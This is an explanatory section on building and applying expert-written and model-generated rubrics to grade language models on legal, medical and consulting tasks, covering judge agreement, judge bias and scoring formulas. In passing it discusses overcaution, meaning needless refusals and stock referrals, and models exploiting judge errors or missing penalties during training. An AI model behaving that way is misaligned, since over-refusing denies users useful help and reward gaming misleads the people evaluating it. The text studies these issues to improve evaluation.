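Many criteria are normative, meaning that they concern what a model should do rather than what is true. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of HealthBench's shared criteria, and by majority vote the models labeled about 70% as normative. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain, but physicians who write criteria are clearly also making policy.

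Rubrics differ, for example, on referring people to a professional. PRBench has a category of legal criteria for flagging limitations, which covers necessary disclaimers and the limits on practicing law without a license. In ClinConsensus, physicians drew on a list of 73 general criteria, including one against replacing useful content with stock phrases such as "please consult a physician" and another against refusing legitimate requests. The two policies are compatible in principle, since a disclaimer can accompany useful advice, but a model trained mostly on PRBench's policy will probably refer people to lawyers more often than one trained mostly on ClinConsensus's.

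In the contract question, the rubric's author could add 3 points for telling the client to consult a lawyer, deduct 3 points for it, or not score it. One such line has little effect, but if a project's instructions require every legal rubric to reward this advice, the model will give it even to lawyers. About half of PRBench's legal tasks come from users with legal expertise, so the right policy depends on who is asking, even within one field.

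Scoring hedging involves a similar choice. C4 gives 3 points for one particular assumption and nothing for general caution, so a model can't earn the points by adding "this may vary" to everything. The physicians in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* matched their wording to the evidence, distinguishing a result that is "suggestive of" a disease from one that is "diagnostic of" it. Matching wording to evidence is probably the best general approach, because it makes overconfidence and excessive caution equally wrong.

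A rubric for refusals has to set penalties for both helping with dangerous requests and refusing safe ones. If a request is partly dangerous, the rubric might give 8 points for declining the dangerous part and deduct 5 for refusing the rest. Reversing those numbers would produce a more helpful and less careful model. The developer's instructions should specify how much risk the public should accept, so that others can see the decision and object, because the chemist or lawyer who picks the numbers has no special authority to make it.

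### Criteria from one country or one kind of firm

Rubric writers also bring assumptions that they may not notice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes a critique of HealthBench by Kenyan researchers, who objected to its Western clinical assumptions, its neglect of tropical diseases and its reliance on expert opinion over stronger evidence. They raised these objections even though HealthBench had recruited physicians from 60 countries.

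Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had a language model judge which parts of HealthBench would suit Japan. It found that 82.1% of the conversations fitted without changes, but only 39.1% of the grading standards did. The second figure probably refers to whole rubrics, because the counts add up to 5,000, one for each conversation. A rubric needs changing if any one of its criteria does, which lowers the figure. Even so, health questions clearly apply across countries more often than the standards for answering them.

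In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), the same group then adapted 79 of the conversations with the help of Japanese physicians. They replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119 and American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones. Some criteria also needed new logic. In a case about cough syrup, simply substituting the Japanese product would have made the criterion penalize a true statement about its ingredients.

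The changes reversed 17.7% of verdicts on the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when researchers simply regraded the same material. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so someone choosing between models could use the translated rubrics without much harm. As with wrong answer keys, the errors would do more damage in training.

Employers may have a similar influence, though nobody seems to have measured it. Twenty of ProfBench's 38 authors were in the United States. Its consultants generally needed two years' experience at one of seven large firms, such as McKinsey or Deloitte, or four years elsewhere, and its finance authors generally came from major banks. One ProfBench criterion requires the answer to present its analysis in a "structured consulting framework format". A partner at one of those consulting firms would expect that format, but a small factory owner might prefer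 a recommendation in plain sentences.

Hiring authors from a wider range of employers would help. So would asking each author to name the guideline, law or employer's custom behind a criterion, because a reviewer could then keep the criteria based on law and question those based on custom.

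## Having a model draft the rubric

The main reason to have a language model draft a rubric is to save time and money, since it can write one in seconds. Wang and colleagues barred the experts who wrote ProfBench from using language models, and each task took 10 to 20 hours of expert time, including writing the prompt and grading sample answers. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal work, three legal experts worked in turn on each question's reference answer and rubric, and each expert was paid $44 to $74 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 each.

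Short rubrics are cheaper. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had clinicians write rubrics for medical notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. A typical rubric had five criteria, and each rubric that passed a quality check took 17.7 minutes of work, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics of similar length for about 2 cents each.

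Experts are affordable for a test with a few hundred questions, but training needs far more rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science. Rubrics for 20,000 prompts would cost $3.5 million at LexRubric's price, $590,000 at the clinicians' price and $400 at o3's. *GenRubric* (2026) trained a rubric-writing model on 207,000 examples, which was affordable only because models had generated the examples too.

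### Five ways to generate criteria

The simplest method is to give a model the prompt and ask for a weighted list of criteria. This is risky for a stumper. A model that misses Amendment 2 when it answers the contract question will probably miss it again when it writes the rubric, and may then award 8 points for $480,000.

Adding the expert's golden output to the request removes that danger, because the request then contains the right figure. *Rubrics as Rewards* generated 7 to 20 criteria per prompt this way. The model can still add unnecessary criteria. One of the paper's sample questions asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers" that a chemist would have corrected. The reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the generated rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work.

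A model can also learn from expert rubrics for similar prompts. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) searched HealthBench for the 20 conversations most like the new one and gave the model the physicians' rubrics for them. These examples show how specific a criterion should be and what tends to matter in such cases, but they can't supply the facts of the new case.

Another method, used in *OpenRubrics* (2025), shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one, asks it for criteria that separate them, and discards rubrics that fail to reproduce the preference. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), this might help because a model asked to describe a good answer lists qualities, such as clarity and completeness, that bad answers often have too. But the method can only find differences between the answers it is given. If every answer to the contract question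 gives $480,000, comparing them won't lead to Amendment 2, so an expert has to write one of the answers.

The last method prunes criteria after testing them on sample answers. For each criterion, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) takes the share of a stronger model's answers that meet it and subtracts the share of a weaker model's. If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet it, the difference is 0.47. Rubricon drops a criterion if the weaker model's share is higher by more than 0.10, or if an evasive answer could satisfy it. When it borrows criteria from spare drafts, it also skips any that every sample answer meets, since those can't help rank the answers.

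That last rule makes sense for a test but is less safe for training. If no current answer to the contract question invents a clause, C6, which penalizes invented clauses, looks useless. But without C6, nothing would discourage the model from starting to invent clauses during training.

### How much a judge model gains from human criteria

The best-known comparison of human and generated criteria is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences already on record, and kept pairs that were hard to judge, for example because the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. Annotators then wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Judge models picked the better answer with no criteria, with their own criteria, or with the annotators' criteria. The table shows how often four of the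 seven judges were right.

| Judge model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the gap as 27%, meaning percentage points. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a gain of 27.1 points, or 47% in relative terms. Across all seven judges, the gains ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points.

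Guessing would be right half the time, so two of these judges did worse than chance without criteria. They did so because the pairs were chosen to be misleading, and the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. But generated criteria can do harm on ordinary pairs too. On three more general tests, Sun and colleagues found that a judge averaged 87.0% without criteria and 78.5% with criteria it wrote itself.

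The generated lists were long but missed many of the human criteria. Five generators recovered between 26% and 54% of them, and more than half of what each one wrote matched no human criterion. Generating more rubrics per prompt didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash did better with two randomly chosen human criteria (75.4%) than with a full list of its own (58.0%).

Some generated criteria favored the opposite answer from the human rubric. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the generated one rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and calculated the savings. Training on a rubric like that would teach a model to skip the kind of caveat that C4 rewards in the contract question.

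Sun and colleagues nearly matched human-written criteria by deriving about 1,000 reusable criteria from some 36,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each prompt, their system picks six of these criteria and applies weights learned from the same pairs. Its accuracy on RubricBench was 82.8%, compared with 83.1% when the same judge used human criteria. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so weighting the criteria was as important as finding them.

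This is an impressive result for cheap criteria, but it has weaknesses. The training pairs came from a dataset that RubricBench also draws on. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but the system may still have learned the preferences of that dataset's annotators. It still trailed human criteria on safety, 83.8% to 92.5%. Most of RubricBench consists of general chat, coding and science questions, so neither paper shows how well a model would draft criteria for legal or banking work.

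### Generated criteria beside physicians' criteria

RubricRAG has better evidence about a profession, in this case medicine. Dhole and Agichtein had a 14-billion-parameter model write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations and compared them with the rubrics physicians had written. When the model was given only the conversation, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart among the generated ones, even by a lenient standard of similarity. Showing it rubrics from similar conversations reduced this to 41% but made its output more repetitive.

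In one conversation, a woman in labor at a rural health post that can't perform surgery asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians give 7 points for advising her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. They deduct 10 for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor can't perform on herself. The model's criteria, such as recommending a transfer and listing warning signs, are sensible but vague.

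The generated rubric also has a worse fault, which the researchers don't discuss. Its five penalties subtract points for good behavior, such as "Does not downplay the urgency". The rewards add up to 17 points and the penalties to −17, so a judge that read the criteria literally would give a perfect answer zero. This may be why physicians' own answers averaged slightly below zero under rubrics generated this way, compared with 37% under the physicians' rubrics. An expert or a simple automatic check could fix such an error in a minute.

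The model was small, and a leading model would surely write better rubrics. Low resemblance also doesn't prove low quality, because two different rubrics can rank answers in the same order.

### Ranking answers with generated rubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues tested whether generated rubrics rank models in the same order as expert rubrics. They used GPT-5.1 to write rubrics, scored answers from eight models with both the generated and expert rubrics, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Averaged over four tests, including PRBench and HealthBench, the correlation was 0.428 for Rubricon and 0.393 for the best rival generator. The advertised 9% improvement is the relative difference between these figures, and a correlation of 0.428 is still far from matching the experts' ranking.

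The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. The model scored 4.5% higher on physicians' rubrics for other prompts when the reward came from Rubricon's rubrics than when it came from the rival's. They didn't train a model with the physicians' rubrics as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show what a developer would lose by going without experts.

All four researchers work for Handshake, a data vendor that could profit from generating rubrics cheaply but also sells experts' time. They recommend that experts always review the drafts. They left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of the comparison because they found some of the expert criteria vague or inconsistent, so disagreement with an expert rubric is sometimes due to the expert's mistakes.

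Shah and colleagues could make a better comparison, because two clinicians had written separate rubrics for each of their 823 cases. For the first four versions of the note-writing software, the two clinicians' rubrics typically ranked 74% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties, while a clinician's rubric and o3's agreed on 67% to 72%. For the last three versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed less often, on 69% to 72% of pairs, and o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' as often or slightly more often.

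The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes the software, attribute this partly to better notes, which are harder to rank, and partly to improvement in o3's rubrics. The second explanation can't be right as stated, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, which the researchers used for every version. A safer reading is that o3's rubrics were about as good as a second clinician's when nearly all the notes were good, and worse when quality varied widely, as it usually does early in training.

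### Training on generated rubrics

Researchers at Scale AI, another vendor, report the most encouraging evidence for generated rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different sources of reward, then used the physicians' rubrics to test it on 1,000 others.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 34.8% |
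| Generated with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Generated without reference answers | 32.0% |

Generated rubrics did as well as the physicians' even though the test used physicians' rubrics, which should have favored training on the same kind. The 1.1-point lead means little because repeated runs may differ by that much. What seems to be the same setup with generated rubrics scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. Rubrics that GPT-4o generated without reference answers reached 34.2%, so a stronger drafting model may partly make up for a missing reference.

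The result suggests that an expert who has written a good reference answer may not need to write the rubric as well. It doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because the reference answers contained their knowledge.

That conclusion depends on the golden output being the right answer, or at least one most experts would accept. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade legal work, calls it an open question whether the result holds in professions where experts disagree about the reference answers. The contract question is a favorable case, since any careful lawyer should arrive at $960,000. If the client asked whether to settle with its customer, one good lawyer might advise settling and another waiting. A model that saw only the first lawyer's answer would probably award points for settling. A lawyer writing the rubric could instead award points for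 either recommendation, as long as the answer weighed the cost of a lawsuit.

The reference answer may also omit the purpose of a question. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of automatic grading for short school answers, compares teachers' rubrics with generated ones. In one biology task, the human rubric based grades on the number and variety of scientific questions a student asked, while the generated rubric based them on depth of understanding. On some of the data, grading with generated rubrics was less accurate in most setups.

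### A model drafts and an expert edits

Vendors can have a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it. Suppose the lawyer who wrote the golden output earns $120 an hour and needs an hour to write the contract rubric, but only 20 minutes to edit a draft. Editing saves $80 per rubric, or $80,000 on a thousand. A different lawyer at the same rate might need another half hour to read the contract first, which would reduce the saving to $20 per rubric. The lawyer who wrote the golden output is therefore the cheapest editor, but a second lawyer is more likely to notice the first one's mistakes.

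Google engineers tried this for grading software repairs. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug from a description of it and the correct repair. One engineer edited the draft, giving reasons for each change, and another confirmed the edits. The engineers revised 44 of the 50 drafts, but the typical change was small, about 276 characters in a 2,000-character draft. They may have changed less than they should have.

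The order in which the model and the experts work matters. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reversed that order by having a model expand and rephrase criteria that experts had written, and agreement between human and model graders fell by 15% to 20%.

The greatest risk in editing is that the expert approves an incomplete draft. A draft of the contract rubric might include every criterion except C4, the one about the assumption that all fees were paid. A busy lawyer may approve it because each line is correct. An answer that states $960,000 as a certainty then scores 22 out of 22, and training rewards the model for leaving out the assumption. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives similar examples of incomplete or loosely worded generated rubrics that let wrong answers pass.

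As a precaution, the expert can take a few minutes to list the essential points before opening the draft, as when editing a model's answer. A model can also help test the draft by writing an answer that satisfies every criterion in it. If the expert wouldn't send that answer to a client, the rubric is incomplete. Rubricon automates this test and adds another that looks for flaws in deliberately bad answers. Together, the two tests raised its correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.395.

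Shah and colleagues checked rubrics differently, by having each clinician pick the best and worst of several notes. They accepted the clinician's rubric only if the best note outscored the worst in every combination of three scoring runs. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, even though experts had written them. A vendor could apply the same check to edited drafts, but it won't reveal an omission that the best and worst answers share.

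That requires some experts to write rubrics without seeing a draft. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping some clinician-written rubrics as a standard for checking the generated ones. At their price, 1,000 such rubrics would cost $29,500, a twentieth of the cost of having clinicians write all 20,000. Comparing them with the drafts for the same prompts would show which kinds of criteria the model tends to leave out, and editors could then check the other 19,000 drafts for the same omissions.

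## Grading answers: judge models, rubric scores and side-by-side comparison

Once the rubric is finished, a developer can use it to grade any number of answers to the contract question. Suppose one model's answer, A, gives $960,000 as the maximum exposure, because Amendment 2 doubles the cap, and stops there. Another model's answer, B, gives $480,000, adds that this assumes the customer paid every fee, and advises written notice within five business days. A lawyer would soon see that B has the wrong figure and that A omits the advice about notice. A judge model checks the same points one criterion at a time.

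### Marking each criterion

In the usual setup, the judge model receives the answer, one criterion and an instruction to decide whether the answer meets it. It returns "met" or "not met", often with a sentence or two of reasoning, and the grading program moves on to the next criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source program that works this way and also allows the verdict "cannot assess". That would suit C6 if the judge hasn't seen the contract. Correct marks for the two answers would look like this:

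| | Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Applies Amendment 2 | +8 | Met | Not met |
| C2 | Gives $960,000 as the maximum exposure | +8 | Met | Not met |
| C3 | Advises written notice within five business days | +6 | Not met | Met |
| C4 | States that the figure assumes all fees were paid | +3 | Not met | Met |
| C5 | Gives $480,000 as the exposure | −8 | Not met | Met |
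| C6 | Cites a clause that is not in the documents | −5 | Not met | Not met |
| | Net points | | 16 | 1 |

Marking each criterion separately takes a lot of computation, since the judge has to process the answer again every time. With six criteria and three judges, grading one answer takes 18 calls. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, uses less computation by giving the judge the whole rubric at once and having it list only the items that the answer fails.

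*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses with the cheaper method of marking all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it marked criteria one at a time and 70.4% when it marked them all in one call. When it didn't write out its reasoning before the verdict, these scores fell to 75.5% and 63.4%.

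### From marks to a score

HealthBench and PRBench divide an answer's net points by the positive points available:

score = net points / total positive points

Answer A scores 16/25, or 0.64, and answer B scores 1/25, or 0.04. Penalties can push this score below zero, so test makers usually add a floor at zero. Akyürek and colleagues apply it to a model's average over all PRBench prompts, while Autorubric applies it to each answer. Suppose a model's answer to the contract question gives $480,000, cites an invented clause and earns nothing else, for a score of −13/25, or −0.52. If the model scores 0.60 on another prompt, its average over the two is 0.04 with PRBench's floor and 0.30 with Autorubric's.

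PRBench also has a second formula, called min-normalized scoring. It gives credit for avoided faults by adding all the possible penalty points (13 in the contract rubric) to the top and bottom of the fraction:

score = (net points + total penalty points) / (total positive points + total penalty points)

Now A scores 29/38, or 0.76, and B scores 14/38, or 0.37, up from 0.04. But a blank page would score 13/38, or 0.34, because it avoids both faults.

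On a single prompt, the two formulas rank answers in the same order, apart from ties that the floor creates. Over several prompts, they can pick different winners. Suppose a second prompt's rubric has no penalties, and the model that wrote A scores 0.40 on it while the model that wrote B scores 0.88. A's model then wins by 0.52 to 0.46 under the first formula, but B's model wins by 0.62 to 0.58 under the second, because the second formula compresses the contract scores into a narrower range and B's wrong figure lowers its score by less.

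The second formula gives the same score whether the author words a criterion as a reward or a penalty. If the author replaced C5 with 8 points for *not* giving $480,000, the first formula would raise A's score to 0.73 and B's to 0.27, with no change to either answer. The second would still give 0.76 and 0.37. It also works for groups of criteria that contain only penalties, where the first formula has nothing to divide by. Akyürek and colleagues therefore use the second formula to compare categories of criteria, such as legal accuracy and risk disclosure, and the first for their main results.

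*MA-Bench* ignores weights and reports the share of criteria passed. By that method A passes four of the six criteria and B passes three, so B gets 0.50, its third score for the same answer. The first formula is probably the best default for professional work, since it gives a useless answer zero and penalizes serious mistakes heavily.

### Do judges agree with experts?

All of these scores depend on the judge marking each criterion correctly. If a judge wrongly marked C2 as not met, A's score would drop from 0.64 to 0.32. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 80% of the time on each criterion marks all six correctly 26% of the time.

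Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its marks with experts' marks. The percentage of agreement can be misleading. In OpenAI's agreement study for HealthBench, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always returned "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Zheng and colleagues and many others therefore use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" marks that are correct with the share of met criteria that it finds, and the score for "not met" is calculated the same way. A judge that always returned "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of 0.44.

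Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.51.

In the HealthBench study, which covered only the shared criteria, the judge model, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. Its agreement with physicians and their agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and that removing the seven most unusual graders hardly changed how often physicians disagreed. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

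The table adds results from *MeditronFO* (2026) and *MoveBench* (2026). *MeditronFO*, a project to train open medical models, retested the HealthBench marks with a newer judge. *MoveBench* is a test of sports and health coaching.

| Field | Measure | Judge models | Experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Macro F1 against physicians | 0.698 | 0.672 | *MeditronFO* |
| Law and finance | Kappa against experts | 0.535 to 0.605 | 0.589 | Akyürek and colleagues |
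| Operational planning | Kappa | 0.54 against the experts' majority | 0.43 against each other | *MA-Bench* |
| Coaching | Agreement with a settled reference | 62.3% to 76.3% | 80.6% to 86.0% | *MoveBench* |

The planning result is less impressive than it looks, because the majority view of four planners is less erratic than any one planner's and so easier to match. The coaching result may be unfair to the judges if the experts' own marks helped to settle the reference. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, the two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final marks. The first two rows are fairer comparisons, and there the better judges did about as well as another expert, which is a modest standard when experts disagree so often.

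### The same answers with different judges

Averages can be much more accurate than single marks, because random errors cancel out. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions, GPT-5.5 graded one model's answers, and its average score in each of five categories was within 1.4 percentage points of two experts' average. That is accurate enough for most choices between models. Training, however, depends on the individual marks, and errors in these can grow as the model learns to exploit them.

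A judge's systematic errors don't average out as it grades more answers. *MeditronFO* reports three HealthBench scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI, using GPT-4.1 as the judge, gave it 53.0%. In a new run, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave it 59.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B gave the same answers 69.3%. Gemma matches physicians as well as they match each other (first row of the table above), so a judge that does this can still produce a score several points away from another judge's. No single correction would fix this, because Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for particular conversations and stricter on the criteria shared across conversations.

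Changing the judge can also change which model wins. Rao and Callison-Burch graded AI research assistants from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's assistant scored clearly higher, 0.69 to 0.62. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Google's lead was small enough to be due to chance. The test's creators had used an older Claude model as the judge, and OpenAI's assistant came out slightly ahead.

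More careful marking reduces the differences between judges. When Pan and colleagues had three judges grade one model's answers with the whole list in one call and no reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%, compared with 62% to 74% with separate calls and written reasoning. That 12-point range is still larger than many differences between competing models, so scores from different judges shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

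### ProfBench: favoritism and cost

A judge's leniency matters most when it favors one company's models over another's. ProfBench allows a direct test of this. Its 38 professionals marked answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 against their own criteria, which produced 7,347 human-marked pairs of an answer and a criterion. Other experts in the same fields marked 1,127 of the pairs again. Kappa was 0.912, so the two sets of marks matched at least 95% of the time. Agreement was far higher than among HealthBench's physicians, probably because ProfBench's criteria are more often about whether an answer states a particular fact.

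Wang and colleagues then tested dozens of judge models on half of the data. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 79.2%, well below the experts' consistency. It did much better in physics (87.3%) than in chemistry (70.2%).

To measure favoritism, the researchers took the share of criteria that the judge marked as met and subtracted the share that humans marked as met, separately for each model's answers. The bias index is the gap between the highest and lowest of these differences. For example, o3 at its low reasoning setting overstated the share by 3.8 points for its own answers, 2.6 for Grok 4's and 1.5 for R1's, so its bias index was 2.3. If it had overstated all three by 3.8 points, the index would have been zero and the models' ranking would not have changed.

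Not every judge favored its own company's model. Grok 4 was most generous to R1. The largest bias came from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which marked down answers from OpenAI's o3 by 14.5 points and Grok 4's by only 0.7. With one answering model from each company, it is also hard to separate bias toward a company from bias toward a certain style. Hisada and colleagues take a sensible precaution when a judge comes from the same developer as a model it is grading: they also report that model's rank under a second judge.

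Judges vary even more in price than in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46 for half of ProfBench, or a little over one cent per mark. Wang and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, with long reasoning for physics, chemistry and style and short reasoning for everything else. It cost $0.70, or about a fiftieth of a cent per mark, and had a macro F1 of 78.7% and a bias index of only 0.5. They picked this combination of settings based on results from the same data, so it may do slightly worse on new tasks.

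### RubricEval: the criteria that judges dispute

Judges can also do well on average but handle a particular group of criteria badly. Pan and colleagues looked for such criteria among those for following instructions, such as keeping to a format or playing a role. Four judge models first marked whole lists of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then marked the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed formed an easy set. Two reasoning models reviewed the judges' arguments about the rest, and the cases on which those two models agreed formed a hard set. Together, the two sets contain 3,486 marks.

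GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3% on the hard set and o3 reached 84.8%. However, o3 was one of the two reviewers that decided the correct marks, so its score partly measures agreement with itself. People checked a sample of 160 marks from both sets and agreed with 85% of them. Newer judges may well do better on these cases.

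On a smaller set that people had also marked, the study's four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed, but a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. A vendor could therefore accept unanimous marks and pay an expert to settle the others. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of the criteria about putting things in a required order, but a short program can often check these without a judge model.

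### Choosing between two answers

A lawyer could also grade A and B without a rubric, by reading them side by side and picking the better one. Some lawyers would choose differently, so researchers collect many choices and turn them into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a strength, θ, and predicts that

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

This is another form of the formula that reward models use to learn from human preferences. Suppose lawyers prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's strength is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. If they prefer B to a third answer, D, in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is 0.41. The model multiplies the odds to predict that A would beat D by 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. If no set of strengths matches all the comparisons exactly, the model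 uses the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

The strengths are only relative. Adding 5 to all three would not change the predictions, and three terrible answers can have the same strengths as three excellent ones. Many judge models are also biased by the order in which they see the options, so a developer should run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes.

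### JudgmentBench: lawyers try both methods

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods directly in JudgmentBench, on 30 tasks from a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. The tasks include drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief and advising a client on what it may do between signing and closing a merger. Former lawyers at large firms wrote the tasks and their rubrics.

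The researchers made answers of three intended quality levels so that they would know which should win. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision, completeness and nuance, and generated 50 answers per level for each task. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

The researchers then recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

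| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favored the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

With three levels and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 (the reverse order). Randomly shuffling the answers would give an average of 0, so an average of 0.150 is not much better than chance.

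The rank correlation pools everyone's choices on a task, so it shows a much larger gap between the methods than single judgments do. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If the comparisons are independent and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling did little for the rubrics because their average scores often put the levels in the wrong order, and more graders would only have made those averages more precise.

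The rubrics did little to help the lawyers tell better answers from worse ones. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the higher-level and lower-level answers earned the same points. Penalties had little effect on the lawyers' results but made GPT-5.4's much worse when it graded with the same rubrics. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded excellent answers more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent answers had a slightly lower net score (7.3 against 7.5). All eight judge models tested recovered the intended order better by comparing answers side by side than by scoring them with rubrics.

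### How much of the advantage is length?

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer answer came from the higher level, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have done far better than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the lawyers redo 300 of their earlier comparisons, after regenerating the lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent ones. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped them in the first round as much as it hurt them in the second, their win rate at equal lengths would be the midpoint, 57%. Length would then account for 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which their original win rate exceeded 50%, or about 66%, and everything else about the answers for the other 7.0 points.

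That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of answers and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Longer legal work may be better because it has room for exceptions and competing readings. Rewriting an answer to reach a word count may also change more than its length. Still, the experiment greatly weakens the case that side-by-side comparison captures subtle professional judgment that rubrics miss.

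There are other reasons not to generalize too far. The intended order reflects what one model produces when told to be excellent. All six qualities also improve together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favored the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons. They may have been less attentive, or their idea of excellent work may have differed from what Claude produced.

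The rubrics were also not designed for this test. They date from 2024, when models made different mistakes, and some are very short, including one with only two criteria. When the researchers checked five of the rubrics against the six qualities, most of the matching criteria concerned completeness. Rubrics that lawyers wrote after reading current models' answers might do much better. All 30 tasks come from work at large American law firms, so the result may not hold for criminal or family law, let alone medicine.

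### When to use each method

Comparison is better for ranking a few answers quickly. At the speeds in JudgmentBench, a lawyer could compare three answers to the contract question in about 6 minutes, while writing the rubric would take about an hour and applying it three times another 14 minutes. Comparison also suits work whose qualities are hard to list in advance, such as a persuasive letter, and OpenAI uses it in GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Graders comparing answers should in principle notice that the six-page memo that earns full marks doesn't give the $960,000 figure until page five. But given the experiment on length, a developer should check that graders don't prefer the memo anyway.

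A rubric is better when the developer needs to know what went wrong. If two answers both miss Amendment 2, the marks on C1 and C2 show that either would give the client the wrong figure, while a side-by-side comparison just produces a winner. A rubric also costs less per answer with reuse, and its scores remain comparable across models as long as the judge and the formula stay the same.

For many professional tasks it makes sense to use both rubric scores and side-by-side comparison. A developer could first use the rubric to discard every answer to the contract question that gives the wrong exposure or leaves out the notice, then ask lawyers which of the remaining answers they would rather send to the client.

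## Using rubric scores as the training reward

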